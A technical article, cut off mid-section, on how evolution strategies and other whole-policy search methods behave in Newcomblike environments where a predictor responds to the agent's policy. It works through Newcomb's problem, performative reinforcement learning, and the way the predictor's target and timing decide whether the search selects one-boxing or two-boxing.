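# Evolution strategies and other whole-policy search in environments that predict the agent

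## Environments that predict the policy, and methods that score whole policies

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards and changes its behaviour to collect more of them. The agent's policy gives the probability of each action in each situation, and a vector of numbers, called the parameters, determines the policy. A policy's return is the total reward it collects in one evaluation.

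Most learning algorithms estimate which actions led to reward and make those actions more likely. Whole-policy search methods, such as evolution strategies, genetic algorithms and finite-difference methods, instead run a complete policy, record its return, do the same for a slightly different policy, and move the parameters towards whichever did better. Population-based training makes the same kind of comparison within a group of learners that also train in the ordinary way.

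In an ordinary environment both approaches aim at the same policies, and using what happens within each evaluation is usually more efficient. The two approaches can favour different policies in a predictor environment, where rewards or transitions depend on the agent's policy as well as on its actions. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), give the example of a self-driving car. Suppose the car picks a careful or an aggressive style at random each morning, and other drivers do not know which. Careful days bring fewer accidents and only modestly longer journeys, so the experiment favours careful driving. Once many careful cars are on the road and people know that they rarely take risks, other drivers begin to cut them off. Journeys take longer, and some of the safety benefit disappears. The experiment measured the effect of careful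 actions under a mixed policy, which is not the same as the effect of a careful policy.

### Newcomb's problem as a decision process

The standard example of a predictor environment is Newcomb's problem, named after the physicist William Newcomb, which the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed in print in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. It may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). A reliable predictor has already put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected one-boxing, and has left the box empty otherwise.

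The argument for taking both boxes is that doing so yields $1,000 more, whatever the opaque box contains. The argument for taking only the opaque box is that agents who do so nearly always leave with $1,000,000, while agents who take both nearly always leave with $1,000. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) links the argument for one box to evidential decision theory, which ranks an action by the outcomes expected given that the agent takes it. It links the argument for two boxes to causal decision theory, which counts only what the action causes. According to *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023), the decision is evidence of the agent's decision rule, which is in turn evidence of what the predictor did.

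Bell and colleagues formulated the problem for learning algorithms as a Newcomblike decision process. This is a Markov decision process, the usual model of reinforcement learning with states, actions, transitions and rewards, except that the transition and reward functions also take the whole policy as an input. The environment may respond to the policy in any way. This distinguishes the model from a game, where the other players choose their best replies.

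Their version of Newcomb's problem has a single state, and the full opaque box is worth 10 and the transparent box 5. If the policy takes one box with probability p, the opaque box is full with probability p, whichever action the agent then takes. One way to build such a predictor is to run a copy of the agent once, with fresh random numbers, and fill the box if the copy takes one box.

One-boxing therefore pays 10 with probability p and 0 otherwise, an average of 10p. Two-boxing pays 15 with probability p and 5 otherwise, an average of 10p + 5. The agent one-boxes with probability p, so the expected return of the policy, J, is

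J(p) = p · 10p + (1 − p)(10p + 5) = 5 + 5p.

The squared terms cancel, so the expected reward rises linearly with p, from 5 for a policy that always takes both boxes to 10 for a policy that always takes one. At every value of p, two-boxing yields 5 more than one-boxing, but the best policy is still p = 1.

### What value-based learners converge to

Value-based algorithms such as Q-learning and SARSA keep a running estimate, called a Q-value, of the future reward from each action in each state. They mostly take the action with the highest estimate and occasionally try the others. Bell and colleagues asked which policies such learners can end up with in a Newcomblike decision process. Their answer uses ratifiability, a concept from decision theory. A policy is ratifiable if every action it takes is a best action given the environment's response to that policy.

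Their theorem assumes that the learner becomes greedy in the limit, meaning that the probability of its taking an action with a lower Q-value shrinks to zero, and that its Q-values become accurate if its policy converges. Under these two conditions, any policy the learner converges to is ratifiable in the states it keeps visiting. This is because the Q-values converge to the true values of the actions under that policy, so the greedy learner's probability of taking any action other than the best ones shrinks to zero.

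In the running example, one-boxing is never a best action, because its value is 5 less than that of two-boxing at every p. The only ratifiable policy is to always take both boxes, so a learner that meets the conditions must converge to that policy if it converges. Its return is then 5, although 10 was available. Near p = 1, the learner occasionally tries two-boxing and gets about 15, compared with 10 for one-boxing. As it shifts towards two-boxing, the predictor fills the box less often, and the values of both actions fall by the same amount.

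The result applies only to policies that a learner converges to, and some learners never converge. Bell and colleagues construct a three-action problem in which a softmax learner, which picks actions with probabilities that rise with their Q-values, almost surely fails to settle. The accuracy condition also requires the learner to keep trying every action. If it doesn't explore forever, a weaker condition applies, which requires only that the actions the policy takes have equal value. Every deterministic policy meets this condition. A value-based learner that stopped trying two-boxing early could therefore stay at one-boxing only because it never learned the value of two-boxing.

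Requiring a policy to be ratifiable does not always reduce the reward an agent can earn. In Death in Damascus, another problem from philosophy, Death predicts which of two cities the agent will be in and goes there, and the agent earns 10 by being in the other one. The best policy, choosing each city with probability ½, is also the only ratifiable one. Bell and colleagues simulated a lopsided version in which the best policy chooses one city with probability ⅔. They found that softmax learners reliably reached this policy if their randomness declined slowly enough.

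### Two slopes for the same policy

The theorem applies to learners that estimate action values, and Bell and colleagues left policy-gradient methods to further work. Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy's parameters directly by following an estimate of the slope of the return. The running example is small enough that we can work out by hand what the most common estimate does.

Give the policy a single parameter θ and let p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), the logistic function, so that p rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as θ grows. Its derivative with respect to θ is p(1 − p). Since J = 5 + 5p, the slope of the return is

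dJ/dθ = +5p(1 − p).

Climbing this slope leads to one-boxing from any starting point.

The score-function gradient, also known as REINFORCE, works from sampled actions. It multiplies the reward that followed an action by the derivative of that action's log-probability, then averages. For one-boxing that derivative is 1 − p, and for two-boxing it is −p. The average is

p · 10p · (1 − p) + (1 − p) · (10p + 5) · (−p) = −5p(1 − p).

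It is the negative of the slope of the return. A learner that follows it from p = 0.9 moves steadily towards two-boxing while its return falls from 9.5 to 5.

The discrepancy comes from a step in the usual derivation. OpenAI's *Part 3*, the policy-optimization chapter of its Spinning Up course, states the step openly: the environment does not depend on the parameters, so the gradients of the environment's own functions are zero. In Newcomb's problem they are not zero. Write q for the probability that the box is full, and keep it separate from p for a moment. The return is then 10q + 5(1 − p), which has two derivatives:

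- with q held fixed, a rise in θ costs 5p(1 − p), because the agent leaves the transparent box behind more often;
- with the agent's own choice held fixed, the return rises by 10 for each unit of q, and since q equals p, a rise in θ adds 10p(1 − p).

The estimate is missing the second item, 10p(1 − p). Adding it to the first, −5p(1 − p), restores +5p(1 − p). More samples do not help, because the estimate is accurate but measures only the first item.

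The harm from the omission depends on the environment. In Death in Damascus, with p now the probability of staying, the return is 20p(1 − p). Its slope is 20p(1 − p)(1 − 2p), and the score-function gradient is exactly half of that. A learner that follows this gradient moves more slowly but still reaches the best policy.

A method that only compares returns never performs the step in question. To estimate the slope at θ = 0, where p = 0.5, it can evaluate candidates at θ = 0.1 and θ = −0.1, which one-box with probabilities of about 0.525 and 0.475. If the predictor responds to each candidate in turn, their expected returns are about 7.625 and 7.375. Dividing the difference by the distance of 0.2 between the candidates gives a slope of about 1.25, which is the value of +5p(1 − p) at θ = 0. The returns already include the effect of the predictor's response, so the method needs no model of the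 predictor or information that one exists.

The result depends on the predictor making a forecast for each candidate in turn. If it had kept its forecast at 0.5 for both, the two returns would have been swapped and the comparison would have favored two-boxing. The returns are also averages, and single evaluations vary widely. At p = 0.5, an evaluation returns 0, 5, 10 or 15 with equal probability, a standard deviation of about 5.6, so one run of each candidate gives almost no information about a difference of 0.25.

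In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built an agent that scores policies directly. It computes the value of each one-boxing probability on a grid, taking the predictor's response into account, and adopts the best. It one-boxes when the predictor is accurate enough. The agent knows the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, so the experiment confirms that scoring policies gives the right answer but doesn't test whether a search could find that answer from returns.

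### Performatively optimal and performatively stable policies

A second body of work, on deployed systems, draws the same distinction. A recommender system changes who uses it and how they use it, so the data it receives after release differ from the data it was trained on. In *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023) write the value of a policy with two labels, one for the policy the agent follows and one for the policy to which the environment has responded. This gives two notions of a best policy.

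A policy is *performatively optimal* if it has the highest value when each policy is evaluated in the environment it produces. A policy is *performatively stable* if no other policy does better in the environment that policy produces. In a problem with one state, stability is the same as ratifiability. In the running example, the stable policy is two-boxing, which earns 5, and the optimal policy is one-boxing, which earns 10.

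Mandal and colleagues show that the two can differ without any explicit predictor. Their example has one state and two actions, a and b, and the policy plays a with probability θ. Action a pays ½ − εθ and action b pays ½ + εθ, where ε is a positive number below ¼. If the policy ever plays a, then b pays strictly more, so no policy that plays a can be stable. Always playing b is stable: at θ = 0 both actions pay ½, and the agent has no reason to change. The average reward for general θ works out as

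½ + εθ(1 − 2θ),

which peaks at θ = ¼ with a value of ½ + ε/8. Playing the worse action a quarter of the time raises the reward for the better one by more than it costs. With ε = 0.2 the optimal policy earns 0.525 per step and the stable one 0.5. The gap is small here and a factor of two in Newcomb's problem, so the size of the loss is a property of the environment that somebody has to measure.

Repeated retraining is a common way to cope with a shifting environment. The developer deploys a policy, lets the environment adjust, solves the adjusted environment as though it were fixed, and deploys the solution. Mandal and colleagues prove that this converges to a stable policy if the environment responds gently enough relative to a penalty term in the objective, and they prove a similar result for single gradient steps. The running example, which has no penalty term, shows that a stable policy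 can have a low return. If the deployed policy has p = 0.9, the box is full 90% of the time. With the environment frozen there, one-boxing averages 9 and two-boxing 14, so retraining selects two-boxing, and on redeployment the return drops from 9.5 to 5. Further retraining leaves the policy unchanged. Sahitaj, Sasnauskas and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Learning in Performative Markov Potential Games*, report a comparable outcome for several agents that learn at once, where independent policy-gradient ascent converges to an approximately stable equilibrium.

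Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, sought the optimal policy rather than a stable one. They point out that stability is neither necessary nor sufficient for optimality, whereas an optimal policy must be stationary, meaning that no small change improves its return once the environment's response is included. Their algorithm is a zeroth-order method, which uses function values and no derivatives. It estimates the full slope from the returns of slightly altered policies. They prove that it reaches an approximately optimal policy in polynomial time. The proof assumes that the environment responds smoothly, that every state is visited regularly, and that the objective includes a bonus for randomness strong enough to outweigh the environment's shifts. It therefore doesn't cover a predictor that flips its forecast at a threshold.

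An ordinary policy gradient fails in Newcomb's problem because its derivation sets a term to zero. Comparing returns is one way to recover that term, but a gradient method that includes it need not fail either. *Performative Policy Gradient* (Basu, Das and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of the policy gradient theorem for environments that shift with the policy, and derives from it what it describes as the first policy-gradient algorithm designed for that case.

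### Whether reinforcement learning one-boxes

Several researchers have nevertheless held that reinforcement learning one-boxes by default. In a comment on Finnveden's *Formalising decision theory is hard* (2019), the AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy argued that any reinforcement learning algorithm that meets Newcomb's problem repeatedly will converge to one-boxing "simply because one-boxing gives it the money". Finnveden agreed, and added that learners without a model of the world arrive at the evidential policy in most or all situations. Oesterheld's *Doing what has worked well in the past* (2018) had already shown that repeating actions that were followed by high rewards in similar problems amounts to evidential decision theory. His *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems* (2019) left open which decision theory describes current algorithms, and he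 later co-authored the theorem showing that value-based learners end up two-boxing.

The two sides have different predictors in mind. If the predictor runs a copy of the agent with the same random numbers, the copy does exactly what the agent does, so the prediction always matches the action. One-boxing then always yields a reward of 10 and two-boxing a reward of 5, which makes this an ordinary decision problem, and every competent learner takes one box. If the copy uses fresh random numbers instead, the prediction depends only on the policy. When an agent that one-boxes with probability p = 0.9 happens to take both boxes, the opaque box is still full nine times in ten.

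| What the prediction follows | Expected return | Slope of the return | Score-function gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| The action, without error | 5 + 5p | +5p(1 − p) | +5p(1 − p) |
| The policy, through a separate draw | 5 + 5p | +5p(1 − p) | −5p(1 − p) |
| Neither; the box is full with fixed probability q | 10q + 5(1 − p) | −5p(1 − p) | −5p(1 − p) |

The first two rows have the same return at every p, so whole-policy search moves towards one-boxing in both. The score-function learner one-boxes in the first but two-boxes in the second.

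Both camps distinguish predicting an agent's action from predicting its policy. Bell and colleagues note that in most versions of the problem, the predictor forecasts the action with some fixed accuracy and the agent cannot randomize unpredictably. An ordinary Markov decision process can model these versions. They think their own version is more realistic for software, because a program can choose actions pseudo-randomly while anyone with its source code can work out the probabilities. Kosoy writes that a perfect predictor needs either a deterministic agent or access to the agent's random bits. She considers the problem harder when the predictor responds to the probability of an action, because the agent can hardly discover that dependence from experience. She also expects the agent to two-box if the predictor analyses only the source code and ignores the agent's choices.

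Her remark about experience holds for a learner that assigns credit to actions. While such a learner is still changing its policy, one-boxing can even look better on average, because the one-boxing trials come mostly from periods when p was high and the box was usually full. This advantage fades as the policy settles, because later trials all come from nearly the same p. A learner that assigns credit to policies varies p on purpose, so it can keep comparing results at different values of p. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work on learners that assign values directly to policies, and report the usual finding that these learners converge to the policy with the highest evidential expected utility among those they consider.

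## Finding out what the predictor responds to

Whole-policy search moves towards one-boxing only when the policies that one-box more often also find the box full more often. An accurate predictor can fail to produce that pattern, because a search involves many policies that it could be predicting. The search evaluates a set of altered parameter vectors, called candidates. An evolution strategy also has a centre, the mean vector around which it draws its candidates. The candidates evaluated between one update and the next form a generation.

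*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) uses a dependence function to describe what a predictor responds to. The function takes the agent's policy and returns the policy of each part of the environment that depends on it, such as a predictor's simulation of the agent. That setting has one agent with one policy, so the function's input is clear. With a generation of 100 candidates, the input could include any of the 100 policies, their average, the centre, or anything that earlier generations did. Whoever runs the search has to find out which of these the predictor uses.

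### How much of the response must be the candidate's own

In the running example, let c be the chance that the opaque box is full when a particular candidate plays. As before, a candidate that one-boxes with probability p has an expected return of

10c + 5(1 − p).

Now suppose that the predictor gives weight w to the candidate's own policy and the remaining weight to the average one-boxing probability of the population, m. Then c = wp + (1 − w)m, and the return is

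10wp + 10(1 − w)m + 5(1 − p).

Every candidate in the generation faces the same m, so the slope of the return across candidates is 10w − 5. One-boxing has the advantage only if w exceeds ½.

With w = 0.3 and m = 0.5, a candidate with p = 0.6 has a full box with probability 0.53 and an expected return of 7.3. For a candidate with p = 0.4, the probability is 0.47 and the expected return is 7.7. The search therefore moves towards two-boxing, even though every member's return would have risen from 7.5 to 8 if the whole population had moved from p = 0.5 to p = 0.6.

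The threshold depends on the payoffs. If the full box is worth B and the transparent box T, the slope is wB − T, and one-boxing has the advantage when w exceeds T/B. With the original payoffs of $1,000,000 and $1,000, the threshold is 0.001. A search can therefore succeed with those payoffs and fail with the running example's, even with the same predictor.

### Why a shared response cancels

The term 10(1 − w)m appears in every candidate's return, so it cancels when the search subtracts one return from another. If the predictor responded only to the population average, the search would therefore move towards two-boxing however much money the predictor put in the box.

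The update rule of an evolution strategy gives the same result. The search multiplies each candidate's return by its perturbation, averages the products and divides by the variance of the perturbations. A constant added to every return therefore adds only the constant times the average perturbation, divided by the same variance. This term is zero in expectation, and exactly zero if the search evaluates candidates in mirrored pairs, one with a perturbation added to the centre and one with the same perturbation subtracted. Without mirrored pairs, a large constant makes the update noisier but does not change its expected direction. The constant has no effect on methods that use only the order of the returns.

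In a small population, each candidate has a noticeable effect on the average. With ten candidates, for example, each supplies a tenth of m. This effect doesn't change how the candidates compare, because a candidate that raises m improves the other candidates' boxes exactly as much as its own.

Economists have the same difficulty with randomized trials in markets. *Experimenting in Equilibrium* (Wager and Xu, 2019) discusses an example from Heckman and colleagues, a trial of college subsidies. A small trial that pays some students and not others measures how the subsidy affects enrolment at today's graduate wages. A subsidy for everyone would produce more graduates and lower those wages, which would discourage some students from enrolling. Both groups in the trial face the same wages, so comparing them misses this effect. In the setup that Heckman and colleagues analysed, ignoring the fall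 in wages put the estimate off by an order of magnitude.

Munro, Wager and Xu (2021), in *Treatment Effects in Market Equilibrium*, separate the direct effect of a treatment from the indirect effect that works through prices. A standard trial estimates the direct effect consistently, but estimating the indirect effect also requires estimates of how people respond to prices. Comparing treated with untreated units can also misestimate the total effect when treated units take something from untreated ones. *Limiting Bias from Test-Control Interference in Online Marketplace Experiments* (2020) describes an eBay email campaign where Blake and Coey found that this naive comparison exaggerated the effect by about a factor of 2. In Newcomb's problem, the direct effect has the opposite sign to the total effect, so a comparison that measures only the direct effect selects the wrong policy.

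### Predictors that read each candidate

The simplest favourable case is a predictor that receives each candidate's parameters before the evaluation and works out p from them. Then c = p, the weight is 1 and the slope is +5. Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, made decision theories compete directly in a simulated population. In such a contest, a one-boxing theory gains on its rivals in Newcomb's problem only if the predictor treats the competitors differently.

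A predictor with access to the parameters may still misjudge p, the probability that the policy one-boxes. Suppose it fills the box with probability g, based on some feature of the parameters that has usually accompanied one-boxing. The return is then 10g + 5(1 − p). If the search can raise g without raising p, it will raise g and lower p, and its return will approach 15 as it selects a policy that two-boxes but that the predictor classifies as a one-boxer.

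Bell and colleagues point out that a predictor may not be able to extract exact action probabilities from source code, but it can always estimate them by sampling. If it samples the candidate's behaviour and fills the box with probability equal to the observed frequency of one-boxing, c still equals p on average. The search then behaves as if the predictor had read p directly, with some added noise.

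The outcome changes if the predictor makes a single yes-or-no prediction from several samples. Suppose it runs the candidate three times and fills the box if at least two runs one-box. Then c = 3p² − 2p³, which is not a fixed mixture, so the condition on w becomes a condition that the slope of c with respect to the candidate's own p exceed ½. That slope is 6p(1 − p), which exceeds ½ only between about p = 0.09 and p = 0.91. A search that starts below 0.09 drifts to pure two-boxing. One that starts above 0.09 settles near 0.91 and earns about 10.2, slightly more than a pure one-boxer, because a policy that two-boxes 9% of the time rarely does so in two or more of three runs.

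### Predictors that read something the generation shares

A predictor may read the centre instead of the candidates. This happens easily when the predictor receives the current saved model and the search adds perturbations later in separate processes. Every candidate then faces the same c, so w is 0 and the slope is −5, however accurately the predictor reads the centre. A predictor that reads only the population average has the same effect.

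If the predictor learned from an earlier generation, the response is again the same for every current candidate, but it affects the returns after a delay. Suppose the centre has settled at p = 0.9, where the return is 9.5. The search lowers p to 0.8 while the box is still full 90% of the time, and the return rises to 10. One generation later the predictor has adjusted, the box is full 80% of the time, and the return is 9. Each step towards two-boxing raises the return at first, then lowers it equally for all candidates in the next generation. Repeated retraining reaches a performatively stable policy in much the same way. A return that keeps falling although the search selects the best candidates in every generation is a sign of such a delay.

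The most direct remedy is to give every candidate its own copy of the environment, with a predictor that has seen only that candidate. This takes some extra computation in simulation, but with real users or markets it can eliminate most of the effective sample. Wager and Xu give the example of a platform with 200 million customers in 100 countries. If it randomizes by country to keep the groups from affecting one another, its effective sample size is at most 100.

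Their own solution keeps the shared environment and corrects the estimate. They vary payments slightly between individual suppliers, measure the response, and use a model of how total supply affects everyone to calculate the effect of changing payments for all of them. In the running example, the measured slope is 10w − 5, and the corresponding correction adds 10(1 − w), the missing response to the population average, which gives +5. The correction works only if the experimenter already knows what the shared response depends on and how strongly the predictor reacts to it, so it can't be used to find out what the predictor responds to.

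### Predictors that read a lineage's past actions

Some environments respond to what the agent did earlier. In a search, the earlier actions may have come from the candidate itself, from its parent, or from an unrelated candidate that used the same copy of the environment. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies a prisoner's dilemma in which a learner plays against its own previous action. Defecting earns ½ after cooperation and −½ after defection. Cooperating earns 0 after cooperation and −1 after defection. Dividing the running example's payoffs by 10 and then subtracting 1 gives these same values, so the game is Newcomb's problem with the previous action in place of the forecast.

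If a candidate stays in one copy of the environment for T rounds and the search adds up its rewards, the first round depends on an inherited action and the other T − 1 rounds depend on the candidate's own. The weight is therefore (T − 1)/T. With one round the weight is 0. With two it is ½, and the search favours neither action. With three or more, the search favours one-boxing. If the search scores only the last round, two rounds are enough for it to favour one-boxing.

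When the search copies a successful candidate over another, the copy can benefit from earlier actions that it did not take. Krueger and colleagues describe a case with five cooperators, each earning 0, in which selection follows every round. One switches to defection and earns ½, so the algorithm copies it over a second learner. In the next round, the copy earns ½ because the learner it replaced had cooperated, while the original defector earns −½ because it had defected. The algorithm then replaces the original with the copy, which swaps one defector for another and leaves three cooperators. They offer this as intuition for how cooperation can persist in population-based training, which a later section covers. This persistence depends on learners usually keeping their own past. Krueger and colleagues could weaken it by context swapping, which rotates learners through the copies of the environment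 so that each inherits another's history.

### Measuring the weight

An experimenter who cannot inspect the predictor can measure w before the search starts. The experimenter puts 50 candidates that always one-box and 50 that always two-box into the same generation, and records how often each group finds the box full. If the predictor mixes the candidate's policy with the population average, the difference between the two frequencies estimates w. If only returns are available, the one-boxers' average return minus the two-boxers' estimates 10w − 5.

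With 100 candidates the standard error of w is about 0.1, which is usually enough to tell whether w exceeds ½. With the original payoffs, however, the threshold is 0.001, so a measured weight near 0 would not show whether w exceeds it. Reducing the standard error to 0.0005 would take about four million evaluations. The test also compares only the two extremes, so a predictor that takes the majority of three samples would give w = 1, even though it responds only weakly to small changes near either extreme.

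If w is close to 0, a second test shows which shared target the predictor uses. The experimenter keeps the centre fixed, replaces every candidate with a one-boxer, and watches when the boxes fill. If they fill at once, the predictor reads the current population. If they fill one generation later, it learns from the previous one. If they never fill, it probably reads the centre.

### Reaction time

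A predictor that responds to the right policy doesn't help the search if it responds after the search has recorded the return. Many environments adjust gradually. *Decision-Dependent Risk Minimization in Geometrically Decaying Dynamic Environments* (Ray, Drusvyatskiy and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a city that announces new parking prices, and drivers adapt over time. In the paper's model, the environment at each step keeps a fraction λ of its previous state and takes the remaining 1 − λ from its full response to the current decision. After n steps with the same decision, the weight on the full response to it is 1 − λⁿ.

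This can go directly into the condition on w. If the search reads the return only at the end, it must hold each candidate for at least 7 steps before the weight passes ½ when λ = 0.9, and for 69 steps when λ = 0.99. If it adds up the rewards from all the steps, it must hold each candidate longer, because the early rewards still reflect the old environment. With λ = 0.9, the average weight passes ½ at step 14.

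Ray and colleagues built the wait into a zeroth-order method. Their algorithm perturbs the current decision, holds the perturbed version for n steps, reads one loss value and updates. They prove that it converges to the performatively optimal decision for sufficiently well-behaved losses. Their bound on the error from incomplete adjustment shrinks in proportion to λⁿ but grows as the perturbation gets smaller, so smaller perturbations need longer waits.

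The algorithm tests candidates one after another in the same environment, so any weight the predictor does not yet give the current candidate falls on the policies tested before it. If a search always tests the two members of a mirrored pair in the same order, this carry-over can bias the search. Resetting the predictor between candidates removes the problem.

### Truncated episodes

Long episodes take a lot of computation, so the parameters are often updated after a short window of steps instead of a whole episode. Vicol, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein (2021) describe the problem with this in *Unbiased Gradient Estimation in Unrolled Computation Graphs with Persistent Evolution Strategies*. A truncated evolution strategy starts all its candidates from one saved state, runs them for K steps and computes an update from their returns. It then discards the states the candidates reached and runs the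 unperturbed centre for K steps to produce the next starting state.

In a predictor environment, the saved state includes the predictor's memory. At the start of each window, that memory contains only the centre's behaviour, so any response that arrives after the window closes is a response to the centre and cancels out. If the predictor takes d steps to react to a candidate, the weight on the candidate's own policy is (K − d)/K when K exceeds d, and 0 otherwise. One-boxing has the advantage only if the window is more than twice as long as the delay. With a delay of 10 steps, the weight is 0.99 for an episode of 1,000 steps but 0 for windows of 10 steps.

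Vicol and colleagues propose persistent evolution strategies, which keep the short windows but let each candidate carry its own state from one window to the next. The search also multiplies each window's return by the sum of all the perturbations the candidate has received so far, instead of by only the latest one.

A two-window case shows why both changes matter. Suppose the search perturbs the one-boxing probability p directly, by ε₁ in the first window and ε₂ in the second, and the predictor fills the second window's box according to behaviour in the first. The return in the second window is

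10(p + ε₁) + 5(1 − p − ε₂).

Multiplying the return by (ε₁ + ε₂)/σ² and averaging gives a slope of 10 − 5 = +5. Under the truncated method, the box reflects the centre, and the return is 10p + 5(1 − p − ε₂). Multiplying this by ε₂/σ² and averaging gives a slope of −5. Carrying the state forward while still multiplying by ε₂ alone would also give −5, because ε₁ and ε₂ are independent and the predictor's response averages out.

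Vicol and colleagues tested persistent evolution strategies on problems without a predictor, but one of these problems causes the same failure. In their influence-balancing task, the gradient of a single parameter has the wrong sign when estimated from short windows. Truncated backpropagation, which computes gradients by calculus within each window, did not converge with windows of 1 or 10 steps and needed about 100 to move in the right direction. Persistent evolution strategies, using 1,000 candidates to reduce noise, nearly matched an exact gradient method. On Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot, the truncated evolution strategy failed, while the persistent version matched full-episode evaluation in slightly fewer environment steps.

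A persistent candidate changes its policy at every window, so a predictor that uses its record from several windows is using data from a series of slightly different policies. Li, Harrison and colleagues (2023), in *Variance-Reduced Gradient Estimation via Noise-Reuse in Online Evolution Strategies*, draw one perturbation at the start of an episode and keep it until the end. They show that, under an assumption about how the loss responds to perturbations, this gives the least noisy gradient estimate in a family that includes the persistent method. Their method also suits predictor environments better, because each candidate keeps the same perturbation while the predictor learns about it.

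Both methods update the centre between windows, so a candidate's state partly reflects older parameters. Vicol and colleagues call this hysteresis and recommend small learning rates to limit it. Removing it completely requires running the full episode for every update. Neither method can capture a reaction that comes after the episode ends, such as a response by users who meet the policy only after release. If the predictor learns slowly, the episode has to be long enough for it to learn (see the section on training for commitments).

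The table gives the result for each target in the running example, assuming an otherwise accurate predictor.

| What the predictor reads | What the search registers | Disposition selected |
|---|---|---|
| Each candidate's parameters | The full response; slope +5 | One-boxing, if the predictor derives p correctly |
| Each candidate's sampled behaviour, with the box filled at the observed frequency | The full response, with added noise; slope +5 | One-boxing |
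| Each candidate's sampled behaviour, by majority of three | A response that is weak near p = 0 and p = 1 | About 91% one-boxing from starts above p = 0.09; two-boxing from starts below it |
| The centre | No difference between candidates; slope −5 | Two-boxing |
| The population average | No difference between candidates; slope −5 | Two-boxing |
| An earlier generation | No difference between candidates; slope −5, with losses one generation later | Two-boxing |
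| A mixture with weight w on the candidate and the rest on the population average | Slope 10w − 5 | One-boxing if w exceeds ½ |
| The previous action in the same copy of the environment, over T rounds | The candidate's own response from round two; w = (T − 1)/T | One-boxing from three rounds on; no preference at two; at one round, two-boxing unless the inherited action correlates with the candidate's policy |
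| Each candidate's behaviour after a delay of d steps, in truncated windows of K steps | Only responses inside the window; w = (K − d)/K, or 0 if K is no longer than d | One-boxing if K exceeds 2d |

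## Choosing a search method

The search needs a rule for turning returns into new parameters, even when every candidate has its own predictor. Finite differences, evolution strategies and genetic algorithms use different rules, and in a predictor environment the choice of rule can change which policy the search selects. In this section, F(θ) is the expected return of the policy with parameters θ when the predictor has responded to that policy. In the running example, F(θ) = 5 + 5p, where p is the logistic function of θ.

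### Finite differences

The coordinate version changes one parameter at a time. For parameter i, it evaluates the policy with that parameter raised by a small step h, evaluates it again with the parameter lowered by h, and computes

gᵢ = [F(θ + heᵢ) − F(θ − heᵢ)] / 2h,

where eᵢ is a vector with 1 in position i and 0 elsewhere. Once it has a slope for every parameter, it moves θ a short distance in the direction of g and starts again. A policy with d parameters therefore costs 2d evaluations per step.

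The random-direction version changes all the parameters at once. It draws a random vector u, evaluates θ + hu and θ − hu, and moves θ along u in proportion to the difference between the two returns divided by 2h. Each step takes two evaluations, regardless of the number of parameters. A single step may point far from the gradient, but the steps average out to it if the entries of u are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The noise in each step grows with the number of parameters (see the section on limiting the number of policy evaluations).

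Both versions climb F itself, provided F is smooth on the scale of h, but some predictors make F jump. Suppose the predictor fills the box only if p exceeds ½, and the search starts at p = 0.3. The box is empty for any two candidates close to 0.3, so their returns differ only because one takes the transparent box more often. The search therefore moves towards two-boxing and a return of 5, although a policy with p just above ½ would earn about 12.5.

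### Evolution strategies

An evolution strategy evaluates a whole cloud of candidates around the centre. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, set out the algorithm that the language-model work described below builds on. It repeats three steps:

1. Draw n perturbations ε₁, …, εₙ, each a vector of independent standard normal numbers.
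2. Evaluate each candidate θ + σεᵢ and record its return Fᵢ.
3. Add to the centre θ the sum of the products Fᵢεᵢ, multiplied by α/(nσ), where α is the learning rate.

This procedure climbs the average return of the cloud,

S(θ) = E[F(θ + σε)],

where E is the average over the Gaussian ε. Salimans and colleagues describe S as a blurred version of F.

To see why step 3 climbs S, take a single parameter and write x = θ + σε for the candidate. The probability density of x is

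f(x) = exp(−(x − θ)²/2σ²) / (σ√(2π)),

and S(θ) is the integral of F(x)f(x) over all x. The centre θ appears in f but not in F(x). Differentiating f with respect to θ multiplies it by (x − θ)/σ², which equals ε/σ. Therefore

dS/dθ = E[F(θ + σε) ε] / σ,

and step 3 estimates the right-hand side from n samples. With many parameters, the same calculation applies to each one.

The derivation never differentiates F, so F may have jumps. If the predictor has a threshold at p = ½ and the centre is at p = 0.3, a wide enough cloud includes candidates above the threshold, and their full boxes enter the update. In large models, the threshold's effect on the update can fade. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) proves that the gradient of S approaches the gradient of F at the centre as the number of parameters d grows, if F is smooth near the centre and σ shrinks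 faster than 1/√d. A threshold at a fixed distance from the centre then stops affecting the update. The next section covers how to set σ.

*Natural Evolution Strategies* (2011) calls this estimate a search gradient and derives it with the log-likelihood trick, which also gives the score-function gradient. The score-function gradient omits the predictor's response because it samples only actions. An evolution strategy samples a whole policy x, and F(x) already includes the predictor's response to x. If the predictor reads the centre θ instead, the return depends on both x and θ. The derivation leaves out the dependence on θ, so the evolution strategy also omits the predictor's response.

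### A worked update with a mirrored pair

Salimans and colleagues evaluate perturbations in mirrored pairs, θ + σε and θ − σε. The estimate from one pair is

[F(θ + σε) − F(θ − σε)] ε / 2σ.

The subtraction cancels whatever the two returns share. Random-direction finite differences do the same calculation when the direction is Gaussian and h = σ, so the two methods differ only in whether the step is small enough to measure the slope of F or large enough to smooth F.

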